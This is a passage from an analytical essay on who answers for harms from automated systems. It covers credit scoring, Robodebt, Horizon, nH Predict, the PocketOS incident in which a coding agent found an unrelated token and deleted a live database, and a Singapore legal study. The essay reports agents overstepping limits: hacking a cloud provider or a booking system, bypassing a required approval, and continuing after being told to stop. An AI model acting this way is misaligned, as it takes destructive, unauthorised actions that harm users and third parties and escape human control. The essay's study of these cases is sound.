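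In another judgment, from February 2025, the CJEU ruled on what a person can learn once Article 22 applies. Langenbucher and Bauer explain in *The European Court of Justice strengthens consumer rights in credit scoring* that an Austrian phone company had refused to extend a woman's contract because a Dun & Bradstreet score suggested she couldn't afford ten euros a month. The court held that she was entitled to an understandable explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data, and that a formula alone was not enough. A company that claims trade secrecy must give the disputed material to the authority or court, which then weighs the company's interests against the person's. The administrative court in Wiesbaden has applied a similar standard to SCHUFA. PPC Land's *German court says SCHUFA must explain why credit scores hurt consumers* reports that the court found SCHUFA's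 generic explanation inadequate for a rejected borrower with a score of 85.96%.

Lenders can try to avoid this by making sure the score isn't decisive. PayTechLaw advises them to assess each application as a whole, document how much weight they gave the score, and perhaps document human involvement. Documented human involvement proves little on its own, because automation bias can lead an employee to sign off on whatever outcome the score points to. A better test, used in OQ's case, is how often people with low scores get the loan anyway.

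### Robodebt: an average as proof of debt

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, calculated welfare debts using simple division, not machine learning. The government paid benefits each fortnight and reduced them according to what the recipient earned in that fortnight, while the tax office held income figures for the whole year. Robodebt compared the welfare and tax records. If they disagreed and the recipient supplied nothing better, it spread the annual income evenly over 26 fortnights and calculated a debt from the result.

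A hypothetical recipient earns 2,000 dollars a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and earns nothing for the other half, when she correctly claims a benefit of 600 dollars a fortnight. The benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above 200 in a fortnight. She owes nothing, because she had no income while she was claiming. But the system averages her annual income of 26,000 dollars to 1,000 a fortnight, which would have reduced her benefit by 400 dollars in each of the 13 fortnights she claimed, and so it calculates a debt of 5,200 dollars.

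Income averaging is accurate for someone who earns the same amount all year, but it fails for casual workers, students and people who move in and out of jobs. These are also the people most likely to need benefits for part of a year. An error rate for the whole population would have hidden this problem.

The averaging caused most of its harm because Robodebt also made recipients responsible for explaining mismatches, sometimes for work they had done years earlier. Previously, a mismatch had been a reason for an official to investigate, for instance by obtaining payslips from an employer. Under Robodebt, if the recipient didn't answer or couldn't find the payslips, the department relied on the average. The law required the department to have evidence of a debt before it demanded repayment, but in practice the department treated the recipient's silence as that evidence.

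Even successful appeals didn't stop the practice. In 2017, Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that reviewed welfare decisions, held that averaging alone couldn't establish a debt. The department didn't appeal, but it kept sending the same letter to other people. The tribunal didn't publish decisions at that level, so other recipients had no way of knowing about his.

The scheme collapsed in November 2019, when the government conceded in the Federal Court that a debt it had raised against Deanna Amato was invalid. In 2021, the judge who approved a class action settlement found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least 1.76 billion Australian dollars from about 433,000 people and recovered about 751 million of it. A royal commission reported in 2023 that government lawyers had warned in 2014, before the scheme began, that it lacked a legal basis. In September 2025, the government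 agreed to pay a further 475 million dollars in compensation.

The department wrote the Robodebt rule itself, had legal advice against it, and heard from its own tribunal that it was wrong, so nobody could blame a supplier's opaque model. This makes Robodebt a useful comparison for cases that involve a more complicated system. Using a machine-learning model to estimate fortnightly income, instead of an average, might have reduced the number of false debts, but the department would still have been demanding money based on an estimate. That estimate would also have been harder to challenge, because a recipient with a payslip could see what was wrong with an average, while few people could say what was wrong with a model's weights.

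### Horizon and the presumption that computers work

The UK Post Office's Horizon system was accounting software supplied by Fujitsu, and it did not involve machine learning either. From about 2000, it showed sub-postmasters, who ran local branches, how much cash they should have. When a branch had less cash than Horizon showed, the Post Office generally held the sub-postmaster responsible for the difference.

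Sub-postmasters had to accept the Horizon software's figures at the end of each accounting period to carry on trading, and the software had no option for recording a dispute. When Horizon showed a shortfall, some paid it from their own savings. Others signed accounts they knew didn't match the cash, which exposed them to a charge of false accounting. Courts convicted more than 900 people in cases that relied on Horizon data, and the Post Office itself brought roughly 700 of the prosecutions.

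English evidence law then made the figures hard to contest. A party in a criminal case who relied on a computer record used to have to show that the computer had been operating properly. Parliament repealed that requirement in 1999, after the Law Commission, the official body that proposes legal reforms, had criticised it as impractical. When the repeal took effect in 2000, just as Horizon was reaching branches across the country, courts went back to an older presumption that mechanical devices were working unless there was evidence otherwise.

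A defendant can rebut the presumption by pointing to evidence of a fault. For Horizon, that evidence was largely in error logs held by Fujitsu, and a sub-postmaster had to know what to ask for. Most of them had only a shortfall they couldn't explain, which looked like theft to the prosecution. In December 2019, the High Court ruled in a civil case brought by 555 claimants that bugs in Horizon had caused false shortfalls and that the early version was not remotely robust. Fujitsu staff could also change branch accounts remotely.

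The presumption was only partly to blame for the wrongful convictions. The Court of Appeal overturned 39 convictions in 2021, mainly because the Post Office had failed to investigate properly and to disclose what it knew about Horizon's faults. Had it done both, the defence would have had what it needed to rebut the presumption. But the presumption made these failures less likely to come to light, because nobody had to produce evidence that Horizon was reliable before a conviction.

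An Act of Parliament quashed most of the remaining convictions in 2024 but left the rule of evidence unchanged. The Ministry of Justice then held a call for evidence on reforming the presumption, from January to April 2025, and the rule was still in force when it closed. Reform is difficult partly because nobody wants prosecutors to have to prove the reliability of every phone that stored a text message. In 2020, a group of lawyers and computer scientists, including the barrister Paul Marshall, proposed to the ministry that the party relying on a system should have to disclose the system's known errors and audits at the outset. This seems better than a general duty to prove that a computer works, because such proof could become a formality under the old law.

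Even a well-designed version of the presumption addresses the wrong issue for AI models. The invoice assistant misreads one invoice in a thousand while working as its developer intended, so evidence that it was "operating properly" on a given day doesn't establish that it read a particular invoice correctly. A court would need to know how often the system is wrong in cases like the one before it.

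### nH Predict: alleged pressure to follow a prediction

A lawsuit in the United States concerns the second kind of rule, a target for agreeing with the system. Medicare Advantage plans are private plans that provide Medicare, the public health insurance for older Americans. UnitedHealth, the largest provider of these plans, used nH Predict, a tool from its subsidiary naviHealth. The tool estimates how long patients will need care after leaving hospital by comparing them with records of past patients. In November 2023, the families of two patients who had died sued UnitedHealth in federal court in Minnesota (*Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group*).

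They allege that UnitedHealth used the predictions in place of doctors' judgement to cut off payment for nursing care. They also allege that naviHealth told its staff to keep patients' stays within 1% of the predicted length, and disciplined or dismissed those who didn't. UnitedHealth denies that nH Predict makes coverage decisions. It describes the tool as a guide to the care a patient may need, and says the company's decisions follow Medicare's criteria and the terms of the plan.

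If the alleged target exists, its effect depends on how naviHealth applied it. One per cent of a 17-day stay is about four hours, so a target for each patient would leave an employee no real discretion. A target for the average across many patients would leave some, because a shorter stay for one could offset a longer stay for another. But an employee who extended one patient's care would then have to shorten someone else's, regardless of what either patient needed.

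The complaint's best-known allegation is that the tool has an error rate of 90%, because patients who appealed against denials won about nine times in ten. That doesn't establish the model's overall error rate, because people with strong cases are more likely to appeal, and the rate among everyone else could be much lower. The complaint also alleges that only about 0.2% of patients appeal. On those figures, 10,000 denials would lead to 20 appeals and 18 reversals, and nobody would have checked the other 9,980. The small number of reversals therefore wouldn't show that the insurer's denials were sound.

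In February 2025, the court dismissed most of the claims but let two proceed, for breach of contract and breach of the contractual duty of good faith. Plan documents had told members that clinical staff and physicians would make coverage decisions, so the judge did not need to review Medicare's own standards to consider whether the insurer had kept that promise. He also excused the families from completing the official appeals process first. The ruling did not decide whether any of the allegations were true, and the case moved on to the exchange of evidence.

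This dispute, like OQ's, depends on whether staff treat a prediction as advice they can freely depart from. If they almost never depart from it, the prediction is a decision, whatever the insurer calls it. UnitedHealth has the records that would settle the matter, which would show how often staff departed from the prediction, in which direction, and what happened to those staff afterwards.

### What the institution answers for when it buys the model

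A bank that buys scores from SCHUFA may know very little about how SCHUFA produces them, but the bank still chooses to use a score and decides whether a low one leads to refusal or a closer look. PayTechLaw notes that under the GDPR each company is responsible for its own processing of the data. An unlawful score doesn't automatically make the bank's use of it unlawful, but this changes if the bank knew the score was unlawful or helped transmit it. A Canadian tribunal similarly rejected Air Canada's argument that it wasn't responsible for what its chatbot had told a customer.

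The institution also decides what error rate it will tolerate, even if it never states one. Before sending any bills, the benefits agency in the earlier example could have investigated 200 flagged people at random and found that roughly 169 of them owed nothing. This test needs no access to the model and costs little compared with billing thousands of people wrongly. It also avoids the weakness in the nH Predict figures because it includes people who would never have appealed. An agency that skips the test can't later claim that the supplier's accuracy figures misled it about its own recipients.

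Suppliers share some of the responsibility. If a supplier reports a false alarm rate of 1% and the true rate is 5%, the agency has a good complaint against the supplier. But the recipients' complaint is still against the agency, which sent the bills and can withdraw them.

Correction is the hardest of these duties to outsource. The Robodebt tribunal could cancel one person's debt but couldn't make the department stop averaging incomes, so a useful appeal has to reach whoever can change the rule. It also has to be decided in time, because a patient whose insurer stops paying for a nursing home must leave or find the money while the appeal runs, and winning months later does little to make up for lost care. Where the institution can wait, as a benefits agency collecting an old debt usually can, the fairer default is to suspend the output's effect until somebody has looked at the evidence.

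An institution can't properly defend an output it can't explain. The CJEU noted that banks generally lack the information a rejected applicant needs. A bank could require the scoring company to provide it under their contract. If the scoring company refuses, the bank can still use the score to decide which applications need a closer look. From 20 November 2026, German consumers can demand that a person review an automated credit check. A reviewer who sees only the score can do little more than repeat the refusal.

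## Tracing one harm to several parties

A rejected borrower has two organisations to ask, the bank and the company that produced the score. An agent often works through several companies' software, and after a harm each company can point to something another did wrong. In April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company, and any of four companies could probably have prevented it.

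### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use for bookings, payments and vehicle tracking. It stored its data with Railway, a cloud host, and used Cursor's coding agent with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The fullest account of the deletion is *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* (2026), which PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, published while most of his recent data was still missing.

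Crane writes that on Friday 24 April the agent was doing a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, a copy of the product for testing. It ran into a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a volume, a block of storage on Railway. It needed a token, a key that lets a program send commands to Railway, and found one in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, but the token could also delete storage. The agent's single command took nine seconds to delete the volume that held the live database.

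Railway's API, which programs use to send it commands, didn't require confirmation. Railway also kept a volume's backups inside the volume, so deleting the volume deleted them too. The newest backup Crane could restore was three months old. The next morning, people arrived to collect rental cars and the firms had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell him whether it could recover the data.

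Railway eventually recovered the data, and Mahmoud Abdelwahab writes on the company's blog that PocketOS has all of it back. According to a reply in the Railway forum thread *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, Railway had a snapshot, which it keeps in case somebody deletes a whole volume. The harm was therefore several days of disruption and emergency work rather than the permanent loss of three months of bookings.

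Abdelwahab confirms that the agent found a long-lived token on disk and that the API deleted the volume at once. Crane is the only source for the routine task, the credential mismatch and the token's original purpose. The evidence for the agent's reasons is weaker, because it comes from an explanation the agent wrote when Crane asked why it had deleted the database. The agent wrote that it had guessed the command would affect only the staging environment, and that it had violated every principle it was given.

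Crane calls this a confession. But a model's explanation of an earlier action is new text, which can sound right without matching whatever led to the action. The rule on destructive commands that the model quoted was also about git, a tool for managing versions of code. The database deletion didn't go through git, so the rule's wording didn't cover it, although its purpose plainly did.

Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, replied to Crane that the deletion "1000% shouldn't be possible". Abdelwahab was more defensive in a later post, writing that the API has always run any command from a user with a valid credential and that customers' automated scripts rely on this. But Railway's dashboard already held deletions for 48 hours so that users could undo them, and Railway has since added the same delay to the API. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database*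 describes the post as an apparent admission of some culpability.

Neither Crane's post nor PC Gamer's *Here we go again* (2026) quotes a reply from Cursor or Anthropic. Crane quotes Cursor's documentation, which advertises guardrails that can stop commands from altering or destroying live systems. He also cites a Cursor employee who in December 2025 acknowledged a critical bug in another safety feature, after an agent kept going despite being told to stop. Crane left the question of Anthropic's responsibility for a later post.

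The table lists what each company could have changed.

| Party | What it could have changed | Why the change might not have been enough |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (developer) | Trained the model to stop and ask when credentials don't match | No training makes a model stop every time |
| Cursor (system provider) | Held any command that deletes data until a person approved it | The person might have approved it without reading |
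| Railway (infrastructure supplier) | Limited each token to one job, delayed deletions, stored backups elsewhere | Limited tokens help only if customers choose narrow limits |
| PocketOS (deployer) | Kept the token off the computer where the agent worked, kept a separate backup | The agent might have found another credential |

Most of the changes in the last two rows apply the rule of least privilege or limit the damage when somebody breaks it. They also affect different parts of the harm. A separate backup, for example, would have shortened the outage from days to perhaps an hour, but it wouldn't have stopped the deletion.

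### Three ways to count causes

Lawyers usually begin with the *but-for test*, which a party meets if the harm would not have happened without its conduct. All four companies probably meet it. For example, if Railway had limited the token to web domains, the command would have failed, whatever the other three did. So Crane correctly argues that Railway could have prevented the loss, but someone at Railway could say the same about PocketOS.

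The but-for test also includes too many people. The engineer who gave the agent its routine task is a but-for cause, and so is whoever hired the engineer. In other cases, the test misses people who contributed to the harm. Suppose two PocketOS employees had each left a working token in a different file, and the agent would have found the second if the first had been missing. Each employee could then correctly say that the database would have been lost even without their token.

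In 2004, the computer scientists Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern proposed a measure that handles this problem. A party's *degree of responsibility* is 1/(1+k), where k is the smallest number of other changes needed to make the party's act decisive. Suppose a candidate wins a vote by 11 to 0. Five other voters would have to switch before any one vote decided the result, so each voter has a degree of 1/6. If the candidate wins by 6 to 5, each of the six winning votes is already decisive, so k is 0 and the degree is 1.

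In the actual PocketOS case, the harm required every safeguard to fail, so each of the four companies has a degree of responsibility of 1. If there had been two tokens, each careless employee would have a degree of 1/2, because the harm would have depended on that employee's token only after one other change, removing the colleague's token.

Four companies that each have a degree of 1 add up to 4, so these degrees can't serve as shares of a single loss. The *Shapley value*, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 for splitting the gains of a joint project, can divide the loss. The method adds the parties one at a time, in every possible order. A party's share is the fraction of orders in which its arrival completes the harm. When all four companies are necessary, the last to arrive completes the harm. Each is last in 6 of the 24 possible orders, so each gets 1/4.

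With two tokens, there are five parties (three companies and two employees), who can arrive in 120 different orders. Each employee completes the harm only by arriving after all three companies and before the other employee, which happens in 6 of those orders.

| | But-for cause? | Degree of responsibility | Shapley share |
|---|---|---|---|
| One token: each of the four companies | Yes | 1 | 1/4 |
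| Two tokens: Anthropic, Cursor and Railway, each | Yes | 1 | 3/10 |
| Two tokens: each careless employee | No | 1/2 | 1/20 |

A second careless employee therefore cuts the share on PocketOS's side from 25% to 10%, although the company has been more careless than before. Much of the result depends on how the parties are listed. If PocketOS counts as one party, its share returns to 25%. Counting a company's failures separately raises its share. If Railway's unlimited tokens and its instant deletions count as two necessary causes, there are five in all, and Railway's total rises to 2/5.

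Shapley shares are more useful when the evidence is measured rates. In OpenAI's simulated office work, a better model and a confirmation policy together cut unintended harm by 15.8 percentage points, but each one's contribution depended on which was added first. The Shapley calculation averages the two orders, crediting the model with 10.2 points and the policy with 5.6. These shares reasonably summarize what each measure prevented, but they don't show whether anyone was wrong to leave one out.

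### From causes to fault

All of these methods treat a careless act and a careful one alike if the harm depended on both. Assigning fault also requires knowing what each party controlled, what it knew or should have known, and what it owed to the others.

Only Railway could limit its tokens or delay its deletions. PocketOS controlled where it kept the token and whether it had a backup with another provider. Anthropic trained the model but did not control which files the agent could read. Cursor controlled which commands its product would run without asking, although such products often let the customer loosen that restriction.

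Railway also knew the most. It had designed the tokens and knew that its API lacked the delay in its dashboard, and Crane says customers had been asking for limited tokens for years. Crane says PocketOS did not know that a token for web domains could delete storage, because Railway gave no warning when PocketOS created it. His complaint about the backups is weaker because, as he points out, Railway's documentation stated that wiping a volume deletes its backups. PocketOS could have learned this before relying on them.

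Chockler and Halpern use a separate measure, the *degree of blame*, to account for what a party knew. It averages the party's degree of responsibility over the situations the party considered possible, weighted by how likely the party thought each one was. Suppose the engineer who saved the token thought there was a 2% chance of it leading to a loss like this one. The engineer's degree of responsibility is 1, but the degree of blame is 0.02. A person at Railway who understood the tokens might have put the chance at 20%, which would give a degree of blame of 0.2. If the calculation uses what people actually believed, a party can lower its blame by not learning about the risk, so a fair version has to use what the party should have believed. Courts apply a similar standard when they consider whether a harm was foreseeable.

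What a party owes depends partly on what it promised. In a reply quoted by PC Gamer, Crane answered a critic who accused him of blaming everyone but PocketOS by comparing himself to a driver whose car was sold with nonexistent airbags. The comparison fits Cursor's advertised guardrails if they were switched on and failed. It doesn't excuse PocketOS for leaving a powerful token where an agent could read it, as Crane concedes: "Our mistake was having a production key on our computer."

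On this evidence, Railway bears the most responsibility. It knew about the danger, had already built the remedy for its dashboard, and could add it to the API within days. PocketOS comes next, and it is also responsible to the rental firms, which did not deal with the other three companies over this software. Cursor's share is hard to judge without knowing how PocketOS had configured the product. Anthropic's share depends on how often the model searches for credentials that nobody gave it, and on whether Anthropic knew it did this.

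### Many hands and responsibility gaps

In the 1990s, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied an older phrase, "the problem of many hands", to computing. When many people contribute to a harm, it is hard to say who is responsible, and each can feel excused by the others' part in it. PocketOS is an example, because several parties could be blamed and there is no agreed way to divide the blame among them.

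A responsibility gap is a different problem, in which nobody seems to qualify for blame. Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Fluid Agency in AI Systems*, credit the philosopher Andreas Matthias with introducing the term in 2004. He starts from the idea that people are responsible for a machine only if they can control it and predict what it will do. A machine that learns can act on rules that no person wrote, so its maker and operator may be unable to do either, and the machine itself can't take the blame.

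One reply is that being responsible for a harm rarely requires having been able to predict the exact act. Nobody at PocketOS could have predicted the agent's command, but by 2026 anyone who followed coding agents knew that they sometimes destroy data. Similarly, drivers are responsible for crashes whose details they couldn't have foreseen.

Others reject the idea that the machine made a decision of its own. An article on AIhub argues that when a system deletes a live environment, the deletion results from permissions that humans defined, training they designed and a deployment they authorised. This is a good answer to a company that blames its agent. But those choices may not explain the deletion, even though people made all of them, because many others made similar choices and lost nothing.

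The law professor Daniel Gervais and John Nay, a fellow at Stanford's Center for Legal Informatics, make a legal version of the reply. As Mondaq's *When Your AI Agent Acts On Its Own* explains, they point out that courts infer intent from conduct and attribute it to corporations, which have no minds. A court could likewise attribute an agent's conduct to the people behind it without treating the agent as a person. Gervais and Nay suggest five factors for deciding when to treat such conduct as intentional:

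- how far the system departed from what a human directed
- whether it pushed on past obstacles towards a goal
- whether its design encouraged people to rely on it
- how hard its behaviour is to explain
- where it was operating, and how vulnerable its users were

The PocketOS agent would score highly on the first two factors, since nobody asked it to delete anything and it went looking for a token. The factors help a court decide whether the conduct counts as intentional, but not which of the four companies to attribute it to.

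Mukherjee and Chang think tracing often can't work because human and machine contributions become too entangled to separate reliably. They think the law should stop trying to separate them and, for injuries, replace the inquiry into causes with strict or no-fault schemes in which a business or sector pays. The PocketOS case only partly supports them. Nobody has shown why the model produced the command, but people could identify the token, the command and the missing delay, and that was enough for Railway to know what to fix.

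These replies largely close the gap for compensation, because the law can make someone pay without finding anyone blameworthy. Since January 2026, according to Mondaq's *California Eliminates The "Autonomous AI" Defense*, California has barred defendants from arguing that an AI system caused a harm autonomously, though they can still dispute causation, foreseeability and their share of the fault. A moral gap could remain if every party took reasonable care and an agent still did damage in a way nobody could have expected. PocketOS isn't such a case, because at least two of the parties had failed to take an obvious precaution.

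### Hilbert's five layers

Martin Hilbert, a communication scholar at the University of California, Davis, has proposed a method for dividing responsibility among everyone who shaped an AI system. In *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (2026), he argues that every machine-learning system begins with a goal that a human chose, and that people make further deliberate choices at each later stage. He arranges these choices in five layers, which fit the PocketOS case as follows:

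- *Objective*, meaning what the system learns to optimise. Anthropic chose this for Claude.
- *Training and alignment*, which covers the data and feedback that shape the model's behaviour. This was also Anthropic's work.
- *Deployment*, which covers the instructions, safeguards and intended use. Cursor wrote the product's standing instructions, and PocketOS added rules for its own project.
- *Use*, meaning the particular request. Somebody at PocketOS presumably assigned the routine task.
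- *Continuing care*, which means watching for harm after release and correcting it. Cursor had public warnings from earlier incidents, and Anthropic may have had some of its own.

For each layer, Hilbert would establish who made the decision, whether it caused the harm, and how to apportion liability. He grades responsibility by how specific each party's intention was and how foreseeable the result was. A user who deliberately bypasses a safeguard would therefore bear more responsibility than one who made an ordinary request.

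The method is useful here because it prevents any company from treating the agent as the culprit. It also includes Cursor's response to the December 2025 bug, which a list of causes from the day of the harm would leave out.

Hilbert's layers are harder to apply to Railway, which neither trained nor deployed the AI system. Railway markets a separate connection for agents, but this agent used the older API directly, as any script could have. Railway's tokens could be placed under deployment, since permissions belong there, but Hilbert assigns that layer to whoever provides or deploys the AI system. His layers follow the making and use of a model, and Railway, the company most responsible for the harm, took no part in either.

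Intention is also an awkward basis for assigning responsibility in this case. Nobody at PocketOS meant to give the agent a token, and Railway presumably didn't mean to let a domain token wipe a customer's data. Hilbert counts a decision to omit a safeguard as a choice, but much of what went wrong seems to have come from oversights, which are better judged by the care a party should have taken.

Hilbert acknowledges four gaps in existing law: how to split liability when many parties build one system, how to prove fault inside an opaque model, what to do about harm that emerges only after deployment, and how to make remedies keep pace with the technology. For splitting liability, he looks to the US Superfund law on hazardous waste. The Brighter Side of News' *New legal framework determines who's to blame for a rogue AI* explains that under this law one party can sometimes be liable for the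 whole cleanup cost when the harm can't be divided. A similar rule would let a rental firm recover its whole loss from one company, and the four companies would then settle their shares among themselves. To help with proof, he proposes that when a foreseeable harm occurs, a company should have to show that it took adequate care.

### The records that tracing needs

A company can show that it took care only if somebody kept a record. For an agent, five kinds matter most:

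- *Credentials*: which token the agent used, who created it, and what it allowed. Without this, Railway couldn't tell the agent's command from one that Crane had typed.
- *Instructions*: the task, the product's standing instructions and the customer's own rules, in their exact words. The git rule shows why the wording matters.
- *Tool calls*: each file the agent opened and each command it sent, with times and results. These would show whether it came across the token by chance or searched for one.
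- *Approvals*: what the agent asked a person to approve, what the screen showed, and which checks somebody had turned off.
- *Versions*: which model, product, settings and documentation were in use. Anyone who tested Railway's API a month later would have found a 48-hour delay that didn't exist on 24 April.

The approvals record could change the verdict on PocketOS more than any other record. Crane doesn't say whether anyone approved the command, or whether PocketOS had allowed Cursor to run commands without asking. If Cursor's guardrails were on and failed, its advertising looks misleading. If PocketOS had switched them off, much of Cursor's share of the responsibility would shift to PocketOS.

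These records sit with different companies, and one company's logs may not be enough. After the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, the company reconstructed more than 17,000 events. But as Weil recounts in *Who should be responsible for OpenAI's hack of Hugging Face?*, it couldn't identify the model behind the attack until OpenAI came forward, five days after Hugging Face disclosed the break-in. A less open attacker might never have come forward. Delegation makes it harder to trace an action to its source. In Harvard Magazine's *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?*, Jordi Weinstock of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center describes an agent that splits a task among thousands of subagents, after which no human can easily reconstruct who did what.

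Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance*, want companies to design these records into agents from the start. *Provenance* here means a record of how each component and each party contributed to a result. They define a party's causal contribution as a difference between two probabilities:

contribution = Pr(harm, given what happened) − Pr(harm, if the party's decisions are removed or neutralised)

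This is the but-for test with probabilities instead of a yes or no. Investigators could estimate the probabilities by replaying the agent from a point in its logs, much as Anthropic did when it restarted its models from the records of their break-ins. To use invented numbers, suppose the agent deletes the database in 10 of 100 replays of the PocketOS task. That count falls to zero if the token is limited to domains, one if there is no token on the computer, two with a more cautious model, and five if Cursor asks for approval. Each party's contribution is the size of the drop, which is 10 percentage points for Railway, 9 for PocketOS, 8 for Anthropic and 5 for Cursor. Dividing each by their total of 32 gives shares of about 31%, 28%, 25% and 16%.

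Hu and colleagues then remove any party that couldn't reasonably have foreseen the harm. They judge this by what an informed party in the same role should have expected, so a party can't avoid responsibility by failing to read the documentation. Any responsibility the parties don't bear falls to an institutional layer, made up of bodies that could have closed the gap through standards, monitoring or compensation but didn't.

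The formula doesn't determine where PocketOS's 28% goes if PocketOS couldn't have foreseen what the token would do. That share could go to the institutional layer, or the other three could absorb it, which would raise Railway's share to about 43%. Both results satisfy the paper's conditions, because Hu and colleagues define the institutional share as whatever is left over. They also let each sector decide how to weigh legal, moral, professional and other kinds of responsibility, so two sectors could assign different shares for the same event. They see this choice as a strength because it brings disagreements about values into the open.

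Their experiments support the more modest claim that monitors trained on agents' logs can often detect, before a run is over, that it is likely to fail. They tested this on four benchmarks. On a web-navigation benchmark, one warning sign was a badly chosen search query, which typically appeared about a quarter of the way through a run and had an estimated failure risk of 51%. Such a monitor might have paused the PocketOS agent when it began to look for a token.

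Hu and colleagues attribute the bad query to the developer of the search skill, for not setting the skill's limits. That is their interpretation, because the monitor's score predicts failure but doesn't measure who caused it, and would be the same if the fault lay with the model.

The most practical part of the proposal applies before any harm occurs. Each party would record its obligations and tell those who build on its product where they can intervene, and somebody would test the combinations of components. Railway would have had to state that every token could delete every volume. Hu and colleagues accept that such records cost money and favour large firms, but argue that distrust limits the use of agents more than paperwork would. The cost is a serious objection for a company the size of PocketOS, unless suppliers like Railway and Cursor keep most of the records by default.

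### What public records show about roles

Public databases of AI incidents contain much less detail than these logs, and even identifying the parties can be difficult. Allmendinger and colleagues began with 9,001 incidents from three databases, covering January 2016 to September 2026. For each incident, they used a language model to read the record and its cited articles and identify the organisations that had provided or deployed the system, using the definitions in the EU's AI Act. A person using AI privately didn't count as a deployer.

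A second model independently coded a tenth of the incidents. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, the two models' agreement was 0.86 to 0.92 on who had provided the system and 0.66 to 0.84 on who had deployed it. Deployers are probably harder to identify because news reports tend to name the famous product rather than the organisation that deployed it. The records named no company in 1,706 of the 3,828 incidents of malicious use.

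The main analysis covers 1,901 incidents in which a company had filed reports with the US securities regulator both before and after the event. Allmendinger and colleagues checked whether those filings mentioned the type of risk involved. In half of the cases, neither the last filing before the incident nor the first one after it did. Filings mentioned the type of risk for 67% of system failures, such as errors and security weaknesses, but for only 2% of harms to society, such as disinformation.

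Companies' filings had mentioned the risk beforehand in 58% of incidents where the company only provided the system, 38% where it both provided and deployed it, and 24% where it only deployed it. Allmendinger and colleagues suggest that deployers may rely on general warnings about defective products, and may not know when a provider changes the system. The figures measure what companies told investors, so they can't show that deployers were more often at fault. They suggest that many organisations using other companies' AI either haven't identified its risks as their own or don't consider them large enough to report.

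The main analysis left out upstream providers, such as a company whose general-purpose model runs inside another company's product. Including them added 53 incidents and barely changed the results. This is weak evidence about how often such models contribute to harm, because the sample excluded private companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, and reporters may not know which model a product uses. Under the study's definitions, Cursor would count as the provider in the PocketOS case and PocketOS as the deployer. Anthropic would appear only in the analysis that included upstream providers, and Railway wouldn't appear at all.

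## Negligence, agency and computer-crime law

A court decides whether the particular person or company being sued is liable for a harm, and finding out what caused the harm doesn't settle that. Keith (2026), in *Panel*, reports a remark by Aaron Rieke, a former official at the US Federal Trade Commission, that lawyers will go after companies rather than models. A claimant can make a defendant liable in two main ways, by showing that the system's act counts in law as the defendant's own or by showing that the defendant was careless in building, setting up or supervising the system.

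### The class-booking case

A defendant is liable in *negligence* if it owed the claimant a duty of care, took less care than a reasonable party would have, and thereby caused a kind of harm it should have foreseen. These elements are much the same in most common law countries, where judges develop the law case by case.

*Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), applies them to an invented case. The agency brought together more than 20 lawyers from government, universities and industry, who met between March and May 2026. Most of them thought existing law could deal with many harms caused by AI agents, but that victims would find their claims hard to prove.

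In their case, Alice uses a personal assistant agent from Company Y. She gives it access to a document with her phone number and card details, stored with a cloud company, Z. With each new task, she tells the agent to ask her before it buys anything or takes any other high-impact action. One day she asks it to sign her up for a popular class that opens for booking at midnight. Z's service is down for maintenance, so the agent can't open the document, and it hacks into Z's servers to get it. The hack prolongs Z's outage and makes other customers' documents public, and some of those customers lose money to identity theft. The agent's written reasoning shows that it would normally have consulted Alice about such a step, but she was asleep and the class might fill up.

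Real agents have done similar things. One member of the group described an agent that had fixed a bug and needed the head of engineering to approve the change. The head of engineering was off work in another time zone, so the agent bypassed the approval. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* mentions an Australian who asked an agent to get him into a sold-out fitness class. The agent allegedly hacked the booking system and removed somebody else.

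### Duty of care

The group agreed that each party could have foreseen that its carelessness might harm Z and Z's customers. It was less sure about *proximity*, the requirement that claimant and defendant be closely enough connected. Company Y has no relationship with Z, and a duty to everyone whose computers its agent might reach would be a duty to the whole world. But companies like Y intend people to use their products on a large scale, and their customers expect them to keep fixing security flaws. Some members also thought that a party with more control over where an agent works should have the people there in mind.

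That last argument is stronger against a deployer than against a model's developer. The invoice company from the earlier example has every supplier's name on file, so it can hardly claim it never considered that a supplier might go unpaid, whereas the developer doesn't know who the suppliers are.

A contract can settle these matters in advance, but only between the people who sign it. Y's terms make Alice responsible for whatever the agent does, but Z and its customers never agreed to them.

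### Breach: what each party could have done

To decide whether a party fell short, the group started from what that party controlled.

| Party | What it controlled | What reasonable care might have required |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Training and safety tests | Training the model to follow instructions and avoid illegal acts, and disclosing where it still fails |
| Tool provider | The software that clicks and types in the browser | Perhaps blocking websites known to be harmful, since the tool itself worked correctly |
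| Company Y (system provider) | The agent's tools, standing instructions and approval features | Testing whether the agent obeys its user, and adding safeguards if it doesn't |
| Alice (user) | Her instructions and the access she gave | Whatever a reasonable non-technical user would do |
| Z (cloud company) | Its own security | Industry-standard protection, without which it might recover less |

Permissions and workflow matter most at this stage. Alice's rule about asking first was only text in a prompt. If Y could have made its product enforce the rule in software but didn't, Z has good evidence of carelessness. If the product had that feature and Alice turned it off, that helps Y. Besides the records needed to trace a harm, Mondaq lists test results and escalation procedures as evidence that can help a defendant.

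For the invoice company, a 500-euro payment cap is strong evidence of care because it works whether or not anyone is paying attention. The clerk's approval is weaker evidence unless the company can show that the clerk had time to read the invoices. The Singapore group accepted that human checks become harder to sustain as agents work faster, and suggested reserving them for riskier actions.

Giving a warning can also count as taking care, but a general statement that agents may behave unexpectedly is too vague for Alice to act on. The group feared that if every company in the chain relied on such disclaimers, the user would bear all the risk.

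### Causation and foreseeability

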